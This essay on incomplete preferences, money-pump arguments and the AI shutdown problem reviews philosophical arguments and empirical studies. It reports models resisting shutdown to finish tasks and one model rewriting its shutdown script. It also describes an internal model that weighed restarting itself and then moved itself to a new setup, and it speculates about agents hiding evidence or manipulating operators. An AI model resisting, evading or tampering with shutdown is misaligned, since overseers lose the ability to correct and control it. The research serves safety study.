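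The rule also changes the possible outcomes of Gustafsson's four-offer money pump. An agent that has refused A− will not later take the apple minus twenty cents, and an agent that has refused B will not later take the orange minus ten cents. So if the agent refuses the first offer, it can end up only with A or B, and it no longer has to pay as a precaution.

However, the rule does not stop the agent from paying at the first offer, because the agent has not yet turned anything down. If it expects to take B at the third offer, it has no preference between doing that and accepting A− immediately. To be sure of not paying, it must also compare A− with everything it could still get, including the apple it would keep by refusing every offer. A complete defence against money pumps therefore requires the agent both to remember what it has turned down and to consider what it could still get.

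### Keeping the status quo

Economists have studied a simpler policy of keeping what you have unless someone offers you something clearly better. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) gave an early account of how this policy can be rational. In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) defends it as a way for agents with gaps to protect themselves from harm.

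Let A+ be the apple plus ten cents. Someone following this policy keeps the apple when offered the orange, and keeps the orange when offered A+, but exchanges the apple for A+. If we inferred preferences from these choices, we would conclude that the person prefers the apple to the orange, the orange to A+, and A+ to the apple. These inferred preferences form a cycle, but nobody can pump money from this person. They only accept exchanges for something they actually prefer, and those preferences are transitive, so they never end up with something worse than what they started with.

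Mandler argues that this policy explains some well-known findings in behavioural economics, such as people demanding more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to the same book, Mandler adds that when people lack preferences between options, choosing arbitrarily endangers goals on which they do have clear preferences, such as greater wealth. Keeping the status quo avoids this danger. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, the philosopher Toby Handfield uses the policy to reply to other philosophers who argue that "better than" is not transitive.

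A series of trades, unlike a single choice, can also reveal whether an agent has a gap between two options or is indifferent between them. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that when an agent trades options it is indifferent between, it never ends up with a worse result, whereas when it trades options it cannot rank, it may.

The policy protects what you have, but it can make you miss a gain. Suppose you hold the apple, and someone offers to exchange it for the orange and then the orange for A+. If you judged each offer alone, you would refuse the orange and never get A+, which you prefer to the apple. To get it, you would need to see that the two exchanges together are a clear improvement, even though you cannot judge either one separately.

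### Strong Maximality

Agents need a rule for deciding which plans are acceptable. If the rule is to choose only an option that is at least as good as every other, it excludes both the apple and the orange when the agent has a gap between them. A more lenient rule allows any maximal option, meaning one to which the agent prefers no other. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that this rule is too lenient if an agent's preferences are intransitive as well as incomplete.

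Bradley's example is a teacher who has only a rough idea of three students' scores:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol are too close to compare in either subject. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley sees nothing irrational in refusing.

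If the teacher has to give one student a prize, both Ann and Carol are maximal. But it seems odd that Carol could win and Bob could not, since the teacher ranks them equally. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first removes every option that the agent ranks below another, then any option the agent ranks equally with a removed one, and so on. Here it removes Bob, then Carol, and leaves Ann.

Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. Gorno and Monteiro show that this condition is equivalent to strong acyclicity, which rules out cycles of weak preferences that contain a strict preference.

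The teacher's method can easily violate the condition. Suppose a fourth student, Dora, has 86–95 in maths and 55–65 in English. Dora ranks above Carol, Carol ranks equally with Bob, and Bob ranks equally with Dora. If the prize has to go to Bob, Carol or Dora, Strong Maximality rules out all three. Agents with transitive preferences avoid this problem, and for them Strong Maximality permits exactly the maximal options.

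### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) adapts Bradley's rule to choices over time. The adapted rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every point it might reach. The agent first finds the plans that are strongly maximal among those still available. It then discards any plan that was worse, at an earlier stage, than another acceptable plan. It may follow any plan that remains.

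In the two-choice pump, the agent may plan either to take A or to go on and take B. If it goes on, B and A− are both maximal among the remaining options. The agent discards A− because it is worse than A, which the agent could have taken earlier, and so takes B. The extra condition only settles cases that the agent's current preferences leave open, so it never requires the agent to choose an option it disprefers.

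Petersen distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which an agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, in which they permit it to. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it. It is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps do not work either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The two-choice pump is non-forcing. Gustafsson's four-offer pump becomes forcing only if we add assumptions under which rationality requires caution.

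The results depend on how the agent plans. A myopic agent considers only its current choice. A naive agent picks the best plan available at each stage, without considering whether it will follow that plan later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them to decide what to do now.

| Agent | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | Unexploitable | No uncertainty |
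| Naive, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Never follows a dominated plan | No uncertainty, or events whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do after them |
| Sophisticated, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Never follows a dominated plan | With or without uncertainty, even if probabilities depend on later plans |
| Resolute | Never follows a dominated plan | Petersen argues for this informally, without a proof |

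The myopic result follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. A series of offers could force a loss only by leading the agent around a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference, and a Suzumura-consistent agent has no such cycles.

The result for the naive agent needs the extra condition about past options because this agent reconsiders its plan at every stage. Petersen proves that its judgments agree over time when there is no uncertainty. Any plan it finds acceptable now will still be acceptable to it later, and any continuation it accepts later would have been acceptable to it at the start.

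Ordinary Strong Maximality is not enough for sophisticated agents. When such an agent has several acceptable options at a later stage, it assumes in turn that it will take each one, works out what it should do earlier in each case, and compares the answers. This can go wrong because an option may be acceptable on a short menu but not on a longer one. For example, the apple is acceptable when the only alternative is the orange, but not when the agent could also have the apple plus ten cents. An agent that compares only the options at one branch of a decision can therefore accept one that it would reject if it compared the options across the whole decision. Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality fixes this problem.

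The last condition in the sophisticated agent's row covers some strange cases. In one, someone decides whether to fill a box by predicting what the agent will do after seeing its contents, so the probability that the box is full depends on a plan the agent carries out later.

All these results assume a finite decision and Suzumura consistent preferences. Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, and some of the proofs require its preferences to stay the same over time. The results for planners assume that the agent knows which choices it might face. If it can take the apple or go on, and wrongly believes that going on leads only to the orange, it may take the apple and then learn that it could have had the apple plus ten cents. Petersen notes that an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between the apple and the orange could make the same mistake, so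 the mistake comes from the agent's ignorance rather than the gap in its preferences.

### Should past options matter?

Dynamic Strong Maximality and the refusal rule both conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Under these rules, an agent that passed up the apple must refuse A−, while an agent that never had that chance may take A−, even if both now have the same options.

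Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires the principle, the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do. An engineer can build an agent that remembers what it turned down, whether or not philosophers consider it rational. The principle also does not help an agent with gaps avoid losses. In the two-choice pump, an agent that ignores the past may take A−, but one that remembers turning down the apple will not. So if training removes agents that lose money, obeying the principle gives an agent no advantage.

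A critic could answer that training might remove the losses by filling the gaps in the agent's preferences instead. An agent with complete preferences needs no special rule about past options, so it might be simpler and easier for training to find. This is a reasonable argument that some agents will end up with complete preferences. But it depends on which solution training is more likely to find, and the need to avoid dominated strategies does not settle that. The special rule can also require little extra memory, since a resolute agent has to store only its plan.

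Losses also put less pressure on an agent to change its preferences than we might expect. If the agent foresees the offers, it can avoid the loss and keep its gaps. If it doesn't, it may never learn that it missed anything, and so have no reason to change. The pressure would then have to come from its developers or from competition with other agents.

### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that this pressure will be strong enough to produce expected utility maximizers. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he considers highly capable AI systems that people will have worked hard to make competent. That work might remove some exploitable preferences, but Bales thinks that removing all of them would probably not be worthwhile.

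Bales begins with a human institution, the company board. Suppose a board has three members and decides by majority vote. If two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle that someone could in principle exploit. Many boards still vote this way, even though companies face fierce competition. Perhaps exploitation is rare, or the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

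A weakness in an AI system's preferences does no harm unless someone exploits it. An exploiter must know those preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control something the system values. Such an exploiter could often use lies, threats or better knowledge of the stock market instead, and these work just as well against an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort improving the system at something else, such as reasoning about finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the agent distinguishes many possible situations. And an AI system that helps to train its successor might not want the successor to satisfy the axioms. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C would pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would see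 as paying for a worse outcome.

This last disadvantage is harder to establish for gaps. If a successor pays ten cents to exchange an orange for an apple, the original system may have no preference between the orange and the apple minus ten cents, and so no objection.

Bales also points out that nobody has a money pump for continuity. The closest is an argument that an agent that violates the axiom might pay a penny to reduce a risk, however small the risk already is. Such a payment isn't a guaranteed loss, and an AI system that gave infinite weight to some catastrophe might make it willingly.

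Bales still expects some pressure towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations that an AI system often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk. But this weaker conclusion still allows for agents with gaps in their preferences, because they can avoid losses by following a rule like Petersen's. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. The mathematics of one-directional functions helps explain how both could be partly right.

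### Describing the agent's choices as maximization

An agent that always maximizes the same one-directional function over plans will never follow a dominated plan, but an agent can also avoid dominated plans without maximizing such a function. Petersen's agents do this by a different method, and they may choose at random between plans they cannot rank.

Petersen's results assume finitely many plans and Suzumura-consistent preferences, so these agents do have one-directional utility functions. The coherence argument depends on the stronger claim that an agent's choices always follow one particular function.

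If an agent has transitive preferences and picks a maximal plan from a single menu, White's theorem implies that we can find a function that fits its choice. If the menu has finitely many plans, *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) implies that we can choose this function so that it gives equal numbers only to plans between which the agent is indifferent. An observer who saw only this choice could therefore describe the agent as having a complete ranking with no arbitrary ties.

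The same is true of an intransitive agent that follows Strong Maximality, if we consider only the plans on the menu. Suppose we add every preference that a chain of weak preferences among those plans implies. The maximal plans in this enlarged ranking are exactly the strongly maximal ones. This is because any chain from a better plan down to the chosen one would include a last strict preference, and Strong Maximality excludes everything indifferent to the less preferred plan in that pair.

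The Complete Class Theorem has a similar structure. In the umbrella example, an undominated policy maximizes a weighted sum of its utilities in the rain and in dry weather. If an agent's preferences need two utility functions, those functions can replace the utilities in the two kinds of weather. When the agent can mix its plans, an undominated plan maximizes a weighted sum of the two functions. The weights describe what the agent picked from that menu, and its choice from another menu could fit different weights.

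This supports Bales's suspicion about modelling, since we can describe an agent's whole life as one plan picked from one very large menu. But Bales also explains that such a description may predict very little, because unless we know something about the utility function in advance, we can find one that fits any behaviour. Suppose someone pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. We can still describe this person as maximizing utility by supposing that they value a banana most at the first exchange, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

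A fixed utility function would let us predict the agent's choices from other menus, but an agent with gaps may not have one that fits all its choices. For the ice cream customer, no single function allows a random pick between mint and pistachio and also between mint choc chip and pistachio. The customer loses nothing by picking at random if only one of these menus is ever on offer.

Suppose both menus are on offer in the same week and the customer does not care which flavour they eat on which day. Then a plan of mint on Monday and pistachio on Tuesday is worse than a plan of pistachio on Monday and mint choc chip on Tuesday. A customer who follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and knows both menus in advance will avoid the worse plan. So if they choose mint on Monday, they must choose mint choc chip on Tuesday, although they could have chosen pistachio if Tuesday's menu had been the only one.

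## The view that utility representation settles little about shutdown

An agent that always shuts down on request and an agent that never does can both maximize a utility function. Some critics therefore think that both sides of the debate about incomplete preferences attach too much importance to whether a utility function can represent an AI agent. They think that resistance to shutdown depends on what the agent values, what it believes when a request arrives and how its developers trained it.

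### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows how to represent any behaviour as utility maximization. An agent's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history of its observations and actions. Shah defines a utility function that gives the agent 1 at each step if it does what its policy specifies, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function because no other behaviour can score higher.

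Here are two agents that receive a shutdown request:

| | Request, then shut down | Request, then block the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first agent | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the second agent | 0 | 1 |

Both agents maximize utility, but the first complies with shutdown and the second resists it. Knowing that an agent maximizes utility therefore doesn't tell us whether it will resist shutdown.

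The recipe works even for the ice cream customer. No single utility function on the three flavours allows all the customer's random picks, but a history includes the menu as well as the choice, so we can assign utilities separately for each menu. When the menu is pistachio and one of the mints, either choice gets 1. When the menu is mint choc chip and mint, mint choc chip gets 1 and mint gets 0. The customer then maximizes utility every time, but we can no longer use the function to predict choices from menus we haven't observed.

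Shah concludes that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function, but it does not try to prevent its own shutdown.

### Limits that restore content

Utility maximization rules out any behavior only if we limit what the utility function can depend on. For example, Bales's fruit trader starts with an apple, pays three cents in all, and ends up with an apple again. This trader does not maximize any utility function that depends only on the final state of the world and is higher when the agent has more money.

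We could instead fix a short list of outcomes and observe choices between lotteries over them. Shah notes that in a deterministic world, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity. With lotteries, they also rule out choices that violate independence.

These limits are extra assumptions about the agent, and they can exclude things that matter for safety. For example, a request to stop is part of the agent's history. If the agent's utility depends only on the final state, and that state contains no trace of the request, the agent cannot value having obeyed it.

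The limits don't imply that an agent will resist shutdown either, because a function of the final state could be highest when the agent is switched off. To predict resistance, we also need a reason to expect a particular kind of function. Developers often reward AI agents for results, so training would penalize an agent that went round in circles. This is a good reason to expect agents with goals, but it comes from facts about training, not from a representation theorem.

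Another approach is to ask what most functions would favour. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a 2023 argument of this kind by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They imagine an agent in a situation its training did not cover, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Suppose one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient agent will no longer choose to shut down. The new function fits the training equally well. If there are many such states, functions that favour shutdown are a small minority.

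Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if its training included no albino snakes. Similarly, it might apply what it has learned about requests to a new kind of shutdown request. This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on counting functions, although a model can also generalize wrongly from its training.

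### Does coherence still push agents towards goals?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion. Grace accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but focuses instead on how an agent with ordinary, slightly inconsistent preferences is likely to change.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to develop a new desire to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, just as a company that keeps any one of three chief executives with different aims makes more progress than one that keeps switching between them. So Grace expects agents to become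 less conflicted versions of what they already were, and to pursue their goals more forcefully.

If the creature prefers having more blue balls, it has a preferential gap, and valuing a red ball at twelve blue balls removes the gap. But a creature that followed a rule like Petersen's could keep the gap and still avoid waste by refusing to trade a red ball for ten blue balls after giving up fifteen to get it.

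AI Impacts lists conditions under which an agent would correct inconsistent preferences by itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to matter, see that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Developers could also change the agent's preferences. There is some pressure to change, then, but it may often be too weak to matter.

Becoming more coherent need not make an agent more likely to resist shutdown. If coherence makes agents act more consistently on the tendencies they already have, an agent that usually shuts down on request might come to do so more reliably.

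### A request changes what the agent believes

Thornley's First Theorem implies that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will act on that preference. Thorstad argues that this does not show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The theorem concerns unconditional preferences, which an agent has before anyone asks it for anything. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but still prefer to drop it when its owner says so.

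Thorstad adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, in which people can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing safely, 4 to shutting down and −1,000 to continuing and causing a catastrophe. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, continuing has an expected utility of about 9.9, so it prefers to continue. If the request raises its estimate to 1 in 100, the expected utility of continuing falls to −0.1, and the agent prefers to shut down.

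The request changes only the agent's beliefs, not its utilities. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works similarly, with an agent that is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence.

A request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that respects people's wishes might not care whether it interfered with the button until someone made a request, and then care a great deal. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of the First Theorem's six conditions.

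These effects depend on the agent's values. If it assigned a catastrophe the same utility as continuing to run safely, the request would not change its choice. If it assigned a catastrophe a utility of −50, it would shut down only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. Anyone who predicts resistance in catastrophic cases must therefore also assume that the agent cares little for people or badly misreads them. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would also frustrate many other goals an agent might have.

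Thornley has argued that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is very different from one that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

### Replies open to Thornley

Thorstad's argument does not refute the First Theorem, because we can still apply the theorem to the agent's preferences after the request. In the first example, the agent prefers shutdown after the request, so if it still meets the six conditions, it will press the button itself. Thornley would count this as a failure, because he wants agents that leave the button under human control. Thorstad drops that requirement because it may be right for an agent to encourage shutdown when a catastrophe is near.

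Thornley could also point out that an agent that would obey a shutdown request may still prefer that nobody makes one, and so hide the evidence that would prompt it. Likewise, the dog could swallow its find while its owner is looking away. An agent that cared enough about people's wishes would not hide the evidence, but the argument would again depend on how much it cared.

A shutdown request changes an agent's beliefs only if the agent thinks people might know something it does not. An agent that is very confident in its own judgement could conclude that its operators are mistaken. Shutdown also matters when humanity is not at risk, since an agent that deletes a hospital's records and will not stop is still dangerous.

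None of these replies shows what trained agents will value. In his theorems, Thornley assumes an agent's preferences and proves what follows from them, so only evidence about real systems can show how much weight those systems give to a request.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models. By Thorstad's account, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it was told that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

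Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, but fell to 2% when it put shutdown above all other instructions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, highlights the finding that models resisted more when the experimenters moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a conversation.

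Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They recreated an earlier version of the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
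| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their task and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. When Gemini failed to comply, it often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

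The test counted any action other than compliance as a failure, even trying to submit answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. The 1,000 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so they do not prove that the model will always comply. Google DeepMind also found that its own instructions worked better than the original experimenters' clarified ones, so small differences in wording matter.

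### Tests from autumn 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more varied situations. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, the overall failure rate was 0.8% on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

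The researchers also ran tests in which the model could not check the request, and others in which they hid a fake request in a file or database that the model read while working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, could check | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
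| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request, but ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check. This fits Thorstad's point that a request works partly by changing what an agent believes. It also means high compliance is not always good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models most likely to stop for their operator, but it usually stopped for an impostor too.

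Some models continued even after confirming that a request was genuine. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after a successful check.

DeepSeek's models have done worse in tests that let them tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports on an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned but did not control. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant tests without added guardrails. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than its predecessors, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down.

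The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) that, during ordinary use, an internal OpenAI model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new setup. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misaligned, but said a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

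### What resistance reveals about preferences

The instruction to finish a task explains much of this behaviour. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one reader argued that the theory predicts this, since staying on helps with almost any task. On this view, clear instructions outweigh the reason for staying on but don't remove it. A reply distinguished a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown during a particular task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, which a model might acquire in training. The experiment is good evidence for the narrow tendency but little evidence for the general one.

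Either tendency could lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button, and the First Theorem does not depend on where a preference comes from. The difference matters more for the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough if a model resists shutdown only to finish its task, but they may not overcome a lasting aversion to shutdown.

Other motives are possible. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way humans protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

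Some apparent resistance may not reflect any preference for staying on. In 18.5% of the failures in developers' sessions that Biyani and colleagues analysed, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Another model, Kimi K3, read a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the command-line tasks, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but these explanations are quite different from a wish to survive.

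A mixed record of resisting and complying is also hard to interpret. On Thornley's behavioural definition, a model that resists 72% of the time has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down. To find out whether it has a preferential gap or is indifferent, we could apply the sweetening test, which keeps the request the same and makes continuing slightly more valuable.

*ShutdownMod* offers a rough version of this test, because the requests arrived at different points in the work. On one set of software tasks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end, when models said more often that they were nearly finished. But on the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called the request suspicious less often. The timing of a request affects more than the value of continuing, so we cannot infer from these results whether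 either model has a gap.

A model that resists shutdown after one instruction and complies after another is not necessarily inconsistent, because the instructions are part of its history. Shah's recipe gives us a utility function that fits both responses, but that function doesn't predict the response to a third instruction. To predict that, we would need to know what the model had learned to value.

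The tests also give the model its goal in the prompt, and Biyani and colleagues note that a model with a harmful goal from training might resist shutdown more strongly. They also note that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. Future tests could detect such manipulation by letting the agent influence whether the operator sends the request.

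## Whether gaps close when an agent can plan or bind itself

If an agent with gaps in its preferences can plan ahead or commit itself in advance, it may settle on a policy that makes it behave as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a capable agent will fill its gaps because it gains by doing so, which would undermine Thornley's plan to use gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Petersen and Thornley think the gaps that matter will survive.

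### A contract over pizza

Wentworth once held the opposite view. He thought an agent could refuse to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, and also refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom, without making any mistake. Nate Soares persuaded him that such an agent misses a gain. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain why, using themselves as the example. John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

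| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

They replace their current pizza only if both prefer the new one, so each has a veto. Together they act like a single agent with two utility functions. This agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the ice cream customer has a gap between pistachio and each of the mints.

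Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza, and will get one offer to swap it. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy, which John vetoes. If they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni, which David vetoes. So they keep whatever they started with.

Now suppose that, before they know which pizza they have, John agrees not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both swaps then go through.

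| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

The chance of anchovy is still one half. The only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The contract also gives the pair a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

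### When the offers are unequal

The contract worked because the two swaps were equally likely. Suppose instead that John and David can always swap anchovy for pepperoni, but can swap mushroom for anchovy only one time in five. If both gave up their vetoes, they would lose anchovy much more often than they gained it, and David would be worse off than without a contract.

They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one in five.

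| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| David draws lots | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The same method works for other odds. Anchovy becomes more likely as John's probability of giving way rises, and less likely as David's rises. One of them can therefore give way with certainty, and the other with whatever probability leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

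Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent can improve its prospects whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They claim only that some contract beats keeping the vetoes, not that this one is the best available. The agent therefore has a reason to change preferences with this pattern, which makes them unstable. If the pattern never occurs, some utility function assigns one option a higher value than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it.

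### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell point out several assumptions in their own argument, including that John and David are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, considering only whether the new pizza is better than the old one. This could happen if a designer or a training process chose the preferences of an agent that did not itself look ahead. But Thornley replies that the designer, not the agent, would then have the reason to fill the gaps, and a designer who wanted a safe agent could leave them open.

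If John and David looked ahead while trading, they would also value a pizza for what they could trade it for. A mushroom pizza would be worth a lot if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas in exchange. Its value would change as they had less time left to trade or learned something new, so their contract would have to be a policy for different circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

Thornley adds that far-sighted traders can get some of these gains by planning. Suppose John and David have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and there is a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni. Planning to accept both offers is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so the plan is better for David and no worse for John. If the chance of the later offer is only 20%, the plan is worth 1.4 to John, less than the mushroom, and the pair have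 a gap between the two options. Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades will come, but John and David need only a probability for each offer.

The contract also depends on shared beliefs. If David thinks offers of pepperoni are common and John thinks they are rare, there may be no odds that both would accept, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Differing beliefs are more of a problem for two people than for an AI agent, which may have two utility functions but only one set of beliefs.

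Each swap must also have some chance of being on offer. If nobody will ever trade pepperoni for anchovy, the agent gains nothing by filling that gap. One reader gave the example of irreversible choices, such as which of two people to save.

Wentworth and Lorell take "no preference" to mean that the agent keeps what it has, whereas Thornley's agents choose at random. In the first pizza example, a pair that accepted each swap half the time would end up with mushroom 25% of the time, anchovy 50% and pepperoni 25%. They would get half the benefit of the contract without signing it, and could get the other half by always accepting. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen and Thornley recommend, would not refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better for both David and John. But accepting only the first swap is worth 3 to David and 1 to John, and accepting only the second is worth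 1.5 to David and 2.5 to John, so each of these plans is better for one of them than accepting both. The agent may therefore pick any of the three plans, and it behaves as if it had signed the contract only if it accepts both swaps.

### From pizza to the shutdown button

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth (2023) applies the argument to an agent that has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button but cares how much it achieves if they don't. Pressing the button corresponds to anchovy, a worse result without a press to mushroom, and a better one to pepperoni.

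Imagine a research agent that is equally likely to face a dull day or a rich day. On a dull day nobody will press the button, and the agent will find two facts in the afternoon. On a rich day someone will press it at noon, but the agent would find eight facts if it kept running. Suppose for now that it can cause or prevent a press at no cost. It has four plans:

| Plan | Dull day | Rich day |
|---|---|---|
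| Leave the button alone | Runs, 2 facts | Shuts down |
| Cause a press on dull days | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| Prevent a press on rich days | Runs, 2 facts | Runs, 8 facts |
| Do both | Shuts down | Runs, 8 facts |

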